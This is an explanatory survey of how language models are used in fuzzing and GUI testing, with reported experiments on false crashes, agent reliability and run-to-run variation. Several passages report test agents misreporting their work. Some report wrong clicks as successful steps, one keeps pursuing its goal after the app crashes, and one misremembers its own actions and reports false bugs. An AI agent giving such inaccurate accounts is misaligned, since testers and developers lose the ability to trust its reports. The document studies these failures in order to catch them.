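An image has one plane for brightness and two for colour. The I444 layout stores the colour planes at full size, while I420 stores them at half the width and half the height, so each needs a quarter of the space. The harness uses the fuzzer's data to pick one of the two layouts but always allocates memory for I420.

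For an image of 64 by 64 pixels, the harness allocates 4,096 bytes for brightness and 1,024 for each colour plane. These sizes are correct for I420, but if the fuzzer picks I444, the encoder needs 4,096 bytes in each colour plane, so it reads past the end of the allocated memory and the sanitizer stops the program.

The crash report appears to show a real bug. The error occurs in `copy_and_extend_plane`, an internal function five calls below `aom_codec_encode`, as if the library had miscalculated a size. The harness also looks ordinary, since it uses standard tools to split the fuzzer's data and calls a public function with arguments of the right types.

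PromeFuzz, an earlier system, had a model judge this crash, and the model wrongly concluded that libaom had a bug. The model received the list of nested calls and a summary of the rules for `aom_codec_encode`, such as that the encoder must be initialised, timestamps must increase and the image format must be supported. The summary was accurate, and the harness broke none of those rules. It broke a rule about how much memory each layout needs, which is in a header file that describes image formats and doesn't appear in the list of calls.

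### Counting the false alarms

Yang and colleagues ran HarnessAgent on 11 C and C++ libraries. A model scored functions by their importance to security, and up to 300 per library were selected. The resulting 1,854 harnesses ran for an hour each. They found 15 real bugs and produced 43 false crashes, so about three-quarters of the crashes were false alarms. Developers had fixed 11 of the 15 bugs by the time the paper appeared.

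The 43 false crashes had three main causes. Some harnesses called an internal function before the library was in the required state. Others mismanaged memory, for example by freeing an object that the library still owned. The rest passed invalid arguments, such as a wrong buffer size. The share of crashes that were false varied greatly between libraries. In liblouis, which translates text into braille, HarnessAgent found four bugs and one false crash. In libpcap, which captures network traffic, it found nine false crashes and no bugs.

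Lyu and colleagues compared FuzzAgent with three earlier systems on 20 C and C++ libraries, although the earlier systems could handle only 16 or 17 of them. PromptFuzz runs each new harness briefly and discards those that fail. PromeFuzz has a model judge each crash, and ProteusFuzz extends PromeFuzz with an agent that revises seeds and harnesses at coverage plateaus. All four systems used DeepSeek V3.2. Each generated harnesses in five separate rounds, followed by repeated 24-hour fuzzing runs. The researchers then checked by hand every distinct crash that a system had kept as a possible bug:

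| System | Possible bugs | Real bugs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptFuzz | 89 | 5 | 94.38% |
| PromeFuzz | 316 | 1 | 99.68% |
| ProteusFuzz | 439 | 4 | 99.09% |
| FuzzAgent | 128 | 102 | 20.31% |

ProteusFuzz's 439 possible bugs came from 313,437 crash reports, which shows how often a fuzzer can repeat a harness's mistake.

Lyu and colleagues ran this comparison on their own system, FuzzAgent, and several of them had also built PromptFuzz. They eliminated 20 of FuzzAgent's 128 crashes when they tried to reproduce them. They reported the other 108 to the libraries' maintainers and dropped six more after the replies, which left 102. Maintainers have acknowledged or fixed 90 of those. If the other 12 all turned out to be false, the false-positive rate would rise from 20% to 30%, still far below the rates of the earlier systems. The rate doesn't account for any real bugs among the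 crashes FuzzAgent discarded.

A crafted file or argument can trigger seven of the 21 bugs in libaom through the library's own command-line tools, without a harness. This is stronger evidence that they are real than a maintainer's reply, because it rules out the harness as the cause.

PromptFuzz looked much better in its original evaluation. *Prompt Fuzzing for Fuzz Driver Generation* (2023) reports 44 distinct crashes in 24 hours, of which 30 were valid bugs, 8 were warnings about how robustly a library handles errors, and 6 were false alarms. The two evaluations used different models and library versions, and may have counted bugs differently. The number of bugs left to find also affects the rate. If harness mistakes cause 40 false crashes in a library and the fuzzer also finds all 20 of its undiscovered bugs, 67% of the crashes are false alarms. If the library had only two bugs left, the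 same harnesses would give 95%. A tool's false-alarm rate therefore depends on which libraries it is tested on and when, so HarnessAgent's 74% isn't directly comparable with any figure in the table.

### Looking at the program while it runs

Lyu and colleagues sorted PromeFuzz's 315 false alarms by cause. In 239 of them, the verdict depended on facts that exist only while the program runs, such as the layout the fuzzer had picked in the libaom harness. In another 55, PromeFuzz hadn't retrieved the relevant rule. In the remaining 21, or 7%, the model had enough evidence but reached the wrong conclusion.

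FuzzAgent therefore collects more evidence before a model gives its verdict:

1. It shortens the harness as far as it can while the same crash still occurs, and runs it again on the crashing input.
2. It stops the program in a debugger and reads the values that matter. For libaom, these are the image format, the details of each plane and the position where the read went out of bounds.
3. The model uses those values to decide which rules to look up, including rules about functions that don't appear in the crash report. An image in I444 format leads it to the header file that defines the layouts.
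4. The model compares each rule with the recorded values and marks it as satisfied, violated or unresolved. An unresolved rule sends it back for more evidence.
5. If the harness broke a rule, the model explains how to correct the harness. If the library failed although every rule was satisfied, FuzzAgent keeps the crash as a possible bug.

A model still gives the verdict, but a person can check the recorded values and the rule. This is much easier than judging a model's opinion of a crash report. A model judging a failing unit test often lacks this kind of evidence.

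Of the 20 false alarms that Lyu and colleagues themselves ruled out, 12 occurred because the agent hadn't found the relevant rule in the documentation, and 8 because it misread the evidence. When the researchers gave the same 20 cases to a newer model, GLM-5.2, it correctly attributed 14 to the harness. The test included no real bugs, so it can't show whether GLM-5.2 would wrongly attribute some of them to the harness too.

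Better evidence would not have settled most of the other six, because they depended on unwritten rules or policy decisions. In one case, FuzzAgent reported that libvpx, another video library, ran out of memory. The maintainers closed the report because the format allows images of up to 65,536 by 65,536 pixels, and they regard the memory use as expected. They considered two other reports, about robustness, outside the scope of the current release. Lyu and colleagues suggest recording such decisions for each library and giving them to the agent. For now, a person still checks each report before it goes to the maintainers.

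### Constraints before fuzzing and callers after it

OSS-Fuzz-Gen, Google's system for generating harnesses with language models, targets functions deep inside a program that existing harnesses don't reach. These functions often assume that earlier code has checked their input. In *FalseCrashReducer*, Amusuo, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Purdue University and Google ran the system on 1,555 functions and got 4,835 crashes, about 70% of which were labelled false.

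Their example is `crxDecodePlane`, a function in LibRaw, a library that reads raw camera photos. The function assumes that the pointer it receives leads to a complete image object. A generated harness gave it up to 2,048 random bytes instead, and it crashed when it followed invalid addresses and sizes. If every real caller passes a proper image object, the crash can't happen in normal use.

Their system, FalseCrashReducer, first tries to prevent such crashes. Before OSS-Fuzz-Gen writes a harness, an agent reads the project's code and lists *constraints* on how to call the function. It covers four things:

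- how to build each input, for example which function creates a valid image object
- limits on individual values, such as a minimum buffer size or a pointer that must not be empty
- relationships between values, such as a pointer and the field that gives its length
- functions that must run before or after the call

About 24% more harnesses then met the target's constraints, but the number of crashes fell by only 2% to 8%. Stricter constraints might prevent more false crashes, but Amusuo and colleagues warn that they could also hide real bugs. For example, a harness that passes only undamaged image objects can't reveal a bug in how the function handles damaged ones, even if a real caller lets them through.

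The larger effect came from a second agent that reviews crashes. It reads the code that calls the crashing function and judges whether the program could fail the same way when started from its normal entry point. This cut the number of reported crashes by 57% to 61%. The reduction is an improvement only if the dropped crashes were false, and the agent decides that by reading the code without running anything.

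The calling code is good evidence of whether a crash in an internal function is a real bug, because all of the function's callers are in the project. It is weaker evidence for a public library function, because outside programs may call it differently. Crashes in public functions have to be judged against the documented rules, as they were for libaom.

Earlier model-based filters also handled doubtful cases by dropping them. The filter in *CKGFuzzer* (2024) labelled any ambiguous crash as misuse of the library, and the paper estimates that this filter reduced manual review by 84.4%. The paper also reports a manual check of a random 10% of the crashes labelled as misuse, all of which were misuse. Some crashes the filter reported as bugs were misclassified because the model had trouble following deeply nested calls.

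### Harnesses that check more than crashes

A harness that only detects crashes misses bugs that make a library return wrong answers. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models*, inspected 1,068 harnesses from OSS-Fuzz and found that 63.9% relied on crashes alone and only 18.9% checked whether the library's functions behaved correctly.

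Qian and colleagues had models add metamorphic relations, such as the rule that calculating a file's checksum in pieces must give the same value as calculating it all at once. Starting from ten existing harnesses, the models proposed 3,475 rules, and the researchers judged 77.3% of them applicable. From these the models wrote 12,351 new harnesses, of which 6,228 passed checks at compilation and at run time. When fuzzed for three hours each, the valid harnesses covered 18.7% more code on average than the originals and triggered 1,528 distinct crashes.

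The 1,528 crashes are not a count of bugs. A harness reports a broken rule by stopping the program, which the fuzzer can't distinguish from a memory error. Nearly a quarter of the proposed rules were not applicable, and the researchers had to check every rule by hand to find them. Adding rules lets fuzzing find wrong answers, but it also means that a model's mistake about what the library should do can cause a false crash, even when the harness calls the library correctly.

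## What goes wrong when a model operates an app during a test?

A fuzzing harness calls a library's functions directly, but many tests have to go through an app's screens, as a user would. Testers let a model operate an app for two purposes. In *free exploration*, the model helps a tool reach as much of the app as possible, and the oracle is a crash. In *plain-language test execution*, the model carries out steps that a person has written down, along with the expected results. A wrong click mostly wastes time during exploration, but during a written test it can cause a false alarm, or a pass for a test that never ran as written.

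### How a screen becomes a prompt

Most tools describe a screen to the model with a screenshot, a list of the elements on it (their text, type and position), or both. Khoee, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Build or Adopt?*, explain how this works in an agent that Volvo uses to test the infotainment screens in its vehicles. For each action, the agent's control program goes through four steps:

1. It takes a screenshot and copies the element list, keeping only elements that a user can operate or that display text.
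2. It sends both to the model, along with the test instructions and a log of earlier actions.
3. It receives an updated checklist, a judgement on whether the test is complete, and one action, such as a tap on a particular element.
4. It checks that the action exists and has the right kind of arguments, works out the centre of the element and taps there.

Suppose an agent has to publish a release on the web page that uses `bump_version`. The element list might look like this:

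```
A  link    "All projects"   from (0, 80) to (240, 140)
B  button  "New release"    from (40, 600) to (320, 680)
N  none of these
```

If the model answers B, the control program taps the point (180, 640). Option N gives the model a way to report that the element it wants is missing. The lettered choices follow a prompt reproduced by Chevrot, Vernotte and colleagues (2025), in *Are Autonomous Web Agents Good Testers?*

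The format check stops malformed requests, but it doesn't catch a correctly formatted tap on the wrong button. The screenshot and the element list can also differ. For example, an icon may have no text in the list, or the list may include a button that another window covers. An agent that taps before an animation has finished may hit whatever appears next.

### Why LLM-Explorer lets rules choose most actions

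GPTDroid, an early exploration tool, sends the model the current screen and the session history and asks for the next action. DroidAgent divides the work among several agents, which propose untried tasks, choose actions and judge whether each task is complete. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM-Explorer* that both tools rely too heavily on the model. Each action takes about 500 tokens and three seconds, and exploring an app usually takes more than a thousand actions. The researchers also expect models to favour an app's main functions and neglect the unusual ones.

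In their view, good exploration depends mainly on not repeating what has already been done, and a model can help by keeping the records. Their tool, LLM-Explorer, builds up three kinds of knowledge about an app:

- **Groups of screens.** Two contact lists with different names on them count as the same screen. A simple rule decides this by ignoring text, selections and scroll position and comparing the remaining elements. Zhao and colleagues also tried a model for this job, but the rule worked better.
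- **Groups of actions.** The model identifies elements that do the same thing, such as the dates in a calendar, so that the tool needs to try only one of them.
- **A map.** This records which action leads from which screen to which.

LLM-Explorer then picks a random untried action on the current screen. If there is none, it picks an untried action from anywhere in the app and follows the shortest known route to it. It makes both choices without the model, which it uses again only to fill in text boxes.

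Zhao and colleagues compared the tools on 20 Android apps for two hours each. They measured the share of an app's *activities*, roughly its separate screens, that each tool reached:

| Method | What chooses the actions | Activities reached | Model cost per app |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Explorer | Rules, using the recorded knowledge | 64.6% | $0.11 |
| DroidAgent | Language models | 60.1% | $16.31 |
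| Humanoid | A small neural network | 52.3% | none |
| DroidBot | Rules | 48.7% | none |
| Monkey | Chance | 31.2% | none |
| GPTDroid | A language model | 28.6% | $1.07 |
| People | | 66.7% | |

LLM-Explorer's lead over DroidAgent is small for a test of only 20 apps, but LLM-Explorer cost 148 times less. The result for GPTDroid is less certain, because Zhao and colleagues had to use another team's reconstruction of it. All the tools ran on models from 2023, and newer models may choose better actions. The experiment measured only coverage, so it doesn't show which tool finds the most bugs.

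LLM-Explorer's model can still group together two buttons that do different things. The tool may then try only one of them and miss a bug that the other triggers.

Newer exploration tools use models to find crashes more directly. TraceDroid, from *From Suspicious Signals to Crashes* (2026), searches an app's code for suspicious passages, links them to buttons and other interface elements, and has a model work out a route to them. MemoDroid, from *Beyond Static GUI Agent* (2026), keeps notes on what it has learned, such as that an expense tracker crashed after it tapped "Save" on a new transaction without choosing a type. A testing tool then tried variations of those steps in similar apps and triggered similar bugs. Such crashes are good evidence of a real bug, because a user could make the same taps.

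### Carrying out a written test

A conventional script for testing a web page finds each button by its position or label in the page's code, so a redesign can break the script without breaking the page. A person following written instructions would simply look for the button, and testers hope that a model can do the same. A test for the publishing page might read:

```
1. Log in.
2. Open the project "parser".
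3. Press "New release".
4. Check that the page shows version 1.2.10.
```

A testing agent has to follow the steps in order and check each expected result, while an ordinary web agent only has to reach a goal, by any route. Chevrot and colleagues measured how well agents carry out tests on three web applications. Professional testers wrote 62 test cases that should pass. The researchers altered some of these to make 51 that should fail, for example by telling the agent to click a "Cancel" button that the page doesn't have.

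The better agent, PinATA, used GPT-4o. It reported a failure on 88% of the tests that should fail, but also on 43% of those that should pass. Its verdict matched the human tester's on 71% of tests, or 61% if a correct failure also has to occur at the right step. In the tests that account for the difference, the agent was right by accident, such as when it got stuck at step 2 of a test that should have failed at step 7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro gave similar results. These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer ones do better in some respects, but later studies still find the same kinds of mistake.

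### Absent buttons, extra steps and loose readings

A model may try to use something that isn't on the screen. Lee found six different invented elements or functions in the scripts of his self-repairing test system. The model had guessed a button's likely name without checking the page. Most such guesses fail quickly, but Lee warns that a script can also act on the wrong element without raising an error. A tool can reduce the risk by comparing each request with the actual element list. *LLM-Guided Scenario-based GUI Testing* (2025) describes another safeguard, a supervising agent that inspects the app after every action and corrects deviations.

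A real button can also do nothing when clicked. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen stayed the same. Comparing screenshots from before and after the first click would have revealed the problem.

Some agents add steps. One of PinATA's tests required checking that a heart icon was red. The agent didn't do the check properly and visited pages that weren't part of the test. In another test, it looked for a pop-up message one step too early and lost its place. Agents can also skip small actions that matter. A site in the same study suggested place names as the user typed each letter. PinATA entered "Rochester" all at once, so it couldn't choose the suggestion or continue.

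Models can also interpret the same written instruction differently. One test in *On the Soundness and Consistency of LLM Agents for Executing Test Cases* (Salva and Taguelmimt, 2025) includes the instruction "Assert that the term 'Course' is present 4 times". Some models took this to mean exactly four times and others at least four, so a page with five would fail or pass depending on the model. The same model could also interpret it differently from one run to the next. Even a clear question can get different answers. In *WebTestPilot*, Teoh, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed five models the same shopping page ten times each, asked whether the cart contained only one item, and got seven distinct answers.

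### When a wrong click looks like success

An agent can click the wrong thing and report that it followed the instructions. Suppose the publishing site has projects called "parser" and "parser-tools", and the agent opens the second when told to open the first. That page also has a "New release" button, so the next step works. The page then shows version 0.4.1 instead of 1.2.10, and the assertion fails. From the report, the version number looks wrong, although the program responded correctly to the agent's clicks. A developer could spend an hour on `bump_version` before noticing that the agent opened the wrong project.

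In Salva and Taguelmimt's experiments, some assertions failed because of earlier navigation errors that the agent had reported as successes. These *silent navigation errors* can also hide a bug if the wrong page happens to satisfy the assertion.

Some failures come from the software around the model rather than from the model's decisions. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, confirmed 335 failures in 40 open-source agents that operate graphical interfaces. These are general assistants rather than testing tools, but they click and type in the same way. In 119 cases, the agent did the wrong thing without stopping or raising an error. One agent had to send a greeting on WhatsApp. It typed the message correctly and clicked where the "send" button was, as a better model would have, but its own transparent status window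 covered the button and received the click, so the message was never sent.

Remembered routes through an app can cause similar errors. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Learn to Test?*, saved the position of a template category in the office app WPS. After an update from version 14.43 to 14.45, a button for ledger details was in that position. In the design they propose, an agent treats its memory as advice, trusting a route only after two further sessions have confirmed it and checking it again whenever the app's version changes.

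### Checks around each action

Salva and Taguelmimt put two checks around each navigation action. Before the action, a *readiness* check asks whether the screen has the elements that the action needs. Afterwards, an *observe* check asks whether the agent completed the action and the screen changed. If either check fails, the test stops with the verdict *Inconclusive*. The tool evaluates the assertions only if every action has passed both checks:

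| What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|
| An action was impossible or had no visible effect | Inconclusive |
| An agent returned an error while checking an assertion | Inconclusive |
| An assertion was false | Fail |
| All assertions were true | Pass |

The third verdict, besides pass and fail, matters because an agent's inability to find a button shows little about whether the program works. A tool with only those two verdicts has to report the agent's problem as a bug or ignore it.

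These checks would stop the agent that clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times, but they would miss the mix-up between "parser" and "parser-tools". The screen changed after that click, and the wrong page also had the "New release" button needed for the next step, so both checks would pass and the test would end in Fail. If the wrong page had no such button, the readiness check would probably catch the error. The checks are therefore better at detecting that an agent is stuck than that it has opened a similar but wrong page.

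Models also take part in the checks. The tool first tries an exact rule. For example, "Click 'Sign in'" requires a link or button with that text. If the rule isn't satisfied, the tool asks a model and continues if the model approves. It checks assertions the same way, so it gives a Fail verdict only if a model also judges the assertion false. This avoids false alarms when the exact rule is too narrow, but it also lets a model overrule an exact check that correctly found no match.

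### Weak unsoundness

Testers call a test *sound* if it never fails a correct program. A plain-language test that a model carries out can't meet this standard, because there is always some chance of a wrong click or a misread page. Salva and Taguelmimt propose *weak unsoundness* as a practical substitute, meaning that a test can fail a correct program only in rare circumstances.

The cutoff for "rare" comes from Six Sigma, a method of industrial quality control. An agent qualifies if it performs its task correctly more than 93.32% of the time, the "three-sigma" level. A test counts as weakly unsound if its steps are simple and unambiguous and every agent qualifies. It also counts as weakly unsound if the tool makes all its checks with exact rules, in which case only the agent that clicks has to qualify.

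Salva and Taguelmimt tested eight open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, running each test 20 times. The tests covered three websites and included steps and assertions with known outcomes. Only the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, exceeded the threshold on all three tasks (clicking, checking readiness and judging assertions), with at least 98% on each. Qwen 3 14B reached 98% on readiness but only 84% on assertions and 78% on navigation. DeepSeek R1 14B couldn't navigate at all. The researchers didn't choose faulty websites, so the experiment measures how reliably models carry out steps, not how many bugs they would find.

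The navigation scores may have been too high because the tool relied on its observe check to decide whether a click had succeeded. The same researchers and several colleagues addressed this the following year in *Specializing LLM Agents for Natural Language GUI Test Execution* (Bardet, Zermache and colleagues, 2026). They had a stronger model, Llama 3.3 70B, also perform each action from the same starting screen. If the two models ended up on different screens, the tool recorded an error and continued from the stronger model's screen, so one mistake wouldn't affect the scores for later steps.

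Across the 11 models tested, scores with and without comparison to a reference model differed by up to 44%. The largest gap was in navigation by Qwen 2.5 3B, which had looked effective at navigation in the earlier study and poor only at assertions. The method is useful for comparing models, but the reference model can also make mistakes, and a team that had a fully reliable one would use it to run the tests.

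### How small errors add up

Salva and Taguelmimt also propose a *consistency measure*, which estimates how stable a test's result will be without running the test many times. For a step that succeeds with probability *p*, the score is:

```
consistency = 1 - 2 × √(p × (1 - p))
```

A step scores 1 if it always succeeds, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.72 (1 − 2 × 0.14) if it succeeds 98% of the time. A test's score is the average of its steps' scores. For a navigation step, the tool first multiplies the clicking score by the readiness score, which is 1 when an exact rule confirms that the screen is ready.

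An average stays the same however long the test is, but the chance of getting through every step doesn't. Teoh and colleagues point out that if each of *n* steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole test succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. The table compares the two calculations:

| Success rate per step | Consistency score | 5 steps all succeed | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
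| 99.9% | 0.94 | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |
| 98% | 0.72 | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 93.32% | 0.50 | 71% | 50% | 25% |

At the 93.32% threshold, a ten-step test runs without an error only about half the time, because each step is another chance to fail. For a 20-step test to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time.

The measure also treats success and failure alike, so a step that fails 98% of the time scores 0.72 as well. Salva and Taguelmimt acknowledge that a predictably wrong model can score high. Their estimates differed from the observed consistency by 11% on average. The error was 2% for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 14B, but 30% for Mistral Nemo 12B.

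Steps in a real run are not fully independent, because an agent may notice a mistake and recover, or one wrong turn may ruin the later steps. Results can be worse than a calculation that assumes independence predicts. In the Volvo study, Khoee and colleagues ran 66 step-by-step tests with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Between 93% and 97% of the agents' actions were correct, but only 55% to 61% of the runs achieved what the test asked for. With GPT-5.1, a run in Volvo's own system took about seven actions, and 97% of them were correct. If errors were independent, about 81% of those runs would contain no wrong action. Wrong actions therefore can't explain all the failures, which also include runs that ended in a timeout or an error.

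Another model, GPT-5.6-sol, judged whether each run had succeeded. Khoee and colleagues checked its judgments by hand for one set of runs on a different app, and its judgments matched theirs in every case that had a clear answer.

### Recovering from mistakes, or hiding them

Khoee and colleagues also tried two general-purpose coding agents, Claude Code and OpenCode, in place of Volvo's own control program. On open-ended tasks in Google Maps, the coding agents made more wrong actions but still succeeded in 78% to 83% of the runs that contained one, compared with 24% to 53% for Volvo's system. The researchers attribute this better recovery to memory. The coding agents keep the whole conversation, so they can notice that a tap had no effect, whereas Volvo's system gives the model only a short log and the latest screens.

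Every system recovered poorly on the step-by-step tests, partly because a test prescribes a route and an agent that has left it can't always return. Reaching the goal by another route would also defeat the purpose of the test. If the "New release" button is broken and the agent publishes the release from a different menu, the test passes despite the bug. One Volvo tester said that after a model update, the agent kept trying to finish its task when the app had crashed, instead of reporting the crash. Khoee and colleagues advise teams to make agents stop and report when the app fails.

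The opposite error is to mistake the agent's own confusion for a bug. In *ARIA*, Azevedo, Lima and Faria (2026) tested another car manufacturer's infotainment system with 30 short scenarios, five of which involved known faults. Their tool, also called ARIA, uses four agents. One looks at the screenshot and decides what to do, another finds the matching element in the list, a third looks at a picture of that element and can reject it, and the last compares the screens before and after the action.

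ARIA detected all five faults, but it reported 13 bugs, so eight were false alarms. Four came from the models' mistakes in navigating or reading the screen. The other four came from limits of the tool, such as gestures it couldn't perform. The five detections are weaker evidence than they look, because three of the faults came from a climate control system that the testers had switched off on purpose, and a fourth was a completely black screen.

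Azevedo and colleagues also gave the whole job to a single agent with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. On its first attempt, it reported a bug in 18 of the 25 bug-free scenarios. It often performed an action correctly, then misremembered what it had done and concluded that the system had misbehaved. ARIA's last agent doesn't receive the earlier navigation, so it can't make this mistake in the same way. On the first attempt, ARIA raised 10 false alarms in the 19 bug-free scenarios where it reached a verdict, but it failed to finish eight of the 30 scenarios. When the researchers reran every reported bug and error with a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, both systems ended up with the same eight false alarms. ARIA cost $4.64 per scenario and the single agent $3.01.

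Longer scenarios were less stable. The researchers ran six scenarios five times each. A check of the status bar gave the right answer every time. The test that switched on a Wi-Fi access point, a setting deep in the menus, produced one pass, two bug reports and two errors, even though the feature worked correctly.

### Turning an expectation into code

WebTestPilot, the tool by Teoh and colleagues, limits what the model has to judge by having it write assertions that a computer can run. For each step, it states what must be true before the action and what must be true afterwards. If the instruction is to add a camera to a cart, the model defines what a product and a cart consist of, and then reads the relevant values from the product page, the earlier cart and the current cart. The final check is ordinary code:

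```python
assert current_subtotal == prior_subtotal + added_total
```

Turning a check into code can catch a wrong subtotal that an agent might overlook if it only looked at whether the camera was in the cart. It also shows how the model interpreted the requirement. For "present 4 times", the model would have to write either `count == 4` or `count >= 4`, and a reviewer could correct a wrong choice.

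In an experiment with 100 bugs planted in four web applications, WebTestPilot completed 99% of the tests. It found 96% of the bugs, and 96% of its bug reports were correct. For the best of three earlier tools, the share of correct reports was 70 percentage points lower. However, planted bugs are easier to count than real ones. The model also still reads the values from the page and decides which rule to check, so the code guarantees only that the comparison is right.

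### Actions with real effects

A test that only reads pages does no damage if it goes wrong, but many useful tests change data. In one of Chevrot and colleagues' test cases, the agent logs in to a marketplace, posts a comment and then deletes it. If the agent deleted the wrong comment, it would leave incorrect data for the next test, and on a live site it would delete a real person's comment.

Repetition increases the risk. The 27 clicks on "ALL RESULTS" were harmless, but the same number on "Pay" could place 27 orders in a shop that doesn't block duplicates. Rerunning a test to check whether its result is stable also repeats its actions.

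Shao and colleagues warn that a misdirected click can submit the wrong form and that an outdated screenshot can lead to a duplicate transaction. The case that they describe in detail is milder, since the WhatsApp message simply never went out. Researchers have limited the potential damage in their own experiments with several safeguards:

| Safeguard | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
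| A copy of the app that testers can reset | Chevrot and colleagues restored each web application before every run | Effects on outside services, such as email |
| Test accounts and separate devices | *Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors* (2026) uses both and provides no way around logins or payment controls | Messages from a test account to real people |
| Disconnected hardware | Azevedo and colleagues used a unit that was not connected to a vehicle | Functions that need a vehicle or a network |
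| Read-only tests | Liu and colleagues evaluated only tasks that change nothing | Purchases, messages and deletions remain untested |
| A list of allowed actions | ARIA permits taps, long taps, swipes and typing | A tap on "Pay" |

Resetting the app protects the test results as well as the data. Returning to the home screen, as ARIA does between scenarios, doesn't undo settings that the previous scenario changed. If one scenario switches Bluetooth on and the next expects it to be off, the second can fail even though nothing is broken.

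A list of allowed gestures does little to prevent unwanted purchases, because buying something takes the same tap as opening a menu. The list would have to specify which screens or buttons the agent may use. Alternatively, the tester could connect the app to a dummy payment service. Liu and colleagues' design separates actions by their consequences. When a remembered route may no longer work after an update, the agent may retry it automatically only if the route changes nothing and needs no login. This is a design requirement, and they haven't shown that their software always enforces it.

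The instructions also have to say where the agent should stop. In the Volvo study, some open-ended tasks involved the travel site Booking.com, and some runs ended at a payment or personal-details page. Khoee and colleagues considered it debatable whether such runs had succeeded. In the batch they checked by hand, the model judging the runs counted all but one of the debatable cases as failures. An agent that sensibly declines to enter payment details can therefore be marked as failing unless the test names the payment page as the end point.

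## Why do the results change from one run to the next?

The Wi-Fi test that Azevedo and colleagues ran five times gave three different results, although the feature worked. People often call any such result flaky, but three different things can change between runs, and each needs its own remedy:

| What changes | Example | Where the cause lies |
|---|---|---|
| The tests that a model writes | One request produces a test of `bump_version("1.2.9")` and the next doesn't | The model |
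| A decision that a model makes while a test runs | An agent opens "parser" on Monday and "parser-tools" on Tuesday | The model |
| The result of a finished test | A saved test fails whenever the server it contacts is down | The test, its environment or the program |

A model that writes different tests each time makes an experiment hard to repeat, but this doesn't harm a project that has already saved one of the tests. A model that clicks or judges during a test can change the result of any run. A flaky test, even one written by a model, can give different results when no model is involved in running it.

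### Why the same request gets different answers

A model's software normally draws each token at random, so two answers to the same request usually differ. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but answers can still vary because computers round decimal numbers. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. Scoring a token takes a huge number of additions, and their order affects the last digits of the score.

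The order in which the software adds numbers can depend on how many requests other customers are sending. A server handles many requests together in a *batch*, and the batch size affects how the software splits long sums into blocks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) calls this the largest source of variation. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a change in the last digits can reverse which one scores higher. The model then continues from different text, and the two answers diverge.

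Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, traced the variation to changes in batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different answers. After the lab rewrote the basic calculations, called *kernels*, to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. An older explanation is that graphics processors run many additions in parallel and may finish them in any order. Simon Willison's blog entry *11th September 2025* (2025) quotes the lab's objection that a model's calculation usually contains no step where the finishing order affects the result, and that servers with other kinds of processor vary too.

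LMSYS has built on this fix in SGLang, a program for running models, so a team with its own copy of an open model can use it. Customers of a hosted model can't install it, and they often have less control over the settings too. GPT-5 accepts only the default temperature of 1, and a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-5 models*, shows the error for a request that sets it to 0.2. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that Claude 5 Sonnet ignores the temperature setting, which is easier to miss than an error because a testing tool that sets the temperature to zero will keep running.

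The provider can also change which model it serves under a given name. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) fixed the versions of their coding agents and the names of their models, but the hosting service determined which build of each model ran, and they had no record of which builds it used. A verdict that depends on a hosted model can therefore change even if the program, test and prompt stay the same.

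### How much the results vary

Average scores can be quite steady. Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, had GPT-5 write test cases for formal specifications, which state requirements in a mathematical language. For each of 43 requirements, such as "Only students can be enrolled in courses", the model wrote three examples that should satisfy the requirement and three that should break it, 258 in all. An analysis program compared the examples with a correct specification that the model hadn't been given. In three runs, 247, 251 and 246 of the examples were valid, or 95% to 97%. For 33 of the 43 requirements, the number of valid examples was the same in every run, although the examples may have differed.

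A model can also make the same mistake in every run. One requirement was "A professor cannot teach colleagues", where "colleagues" meant professors who teach a course together. GPT-5 took it to mean any other professor. In each of three runs, it wrote three examples meant to break this requirement, and all nine were invalid. Comparing the runs would not have exposed the mistake, because it appeared in all three.

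Individual results vary much more than averages do, so a stable average doesn't mean that a developer can rely on the verdict on one particular change. The benchmark in *AgentLens* (2026) scores coding agents from 0 to 100. Five runs with the model GLM-5.1 had an average score of 67.28 and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of only 0.94. Yet the agent passed 15 of the benchmark's 32 combinations of task and user every time, failed one every time, and got mixed results on the other 16. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 coding tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail across two runs at a temperature of zero.

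*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments. Agents tried to fix 500 real GitHub issues, and unit tests checked whether each fix worked. The researchers tested 12 set-ups, combining three models, two temperatures and two agent programs, and ran each ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. The best and worst runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in the share of issues fixed. Setting the temperature to zero never reduced the spread and sometimes increased it.

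One agent solved 34.4% of the issues in an average run. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five, so a single success is weak evidence that the agent can solve the same issue again.

Runs usually diverged within the first 1% of the text. With one agent, the first difference typically came at token 5 at the model's usual temperature and at token 56 at temperature zero. In one pair of temperature-zero runs on an issue in the web framework Django, the agent wrote the same 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run looked inside a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and fixed the issue.

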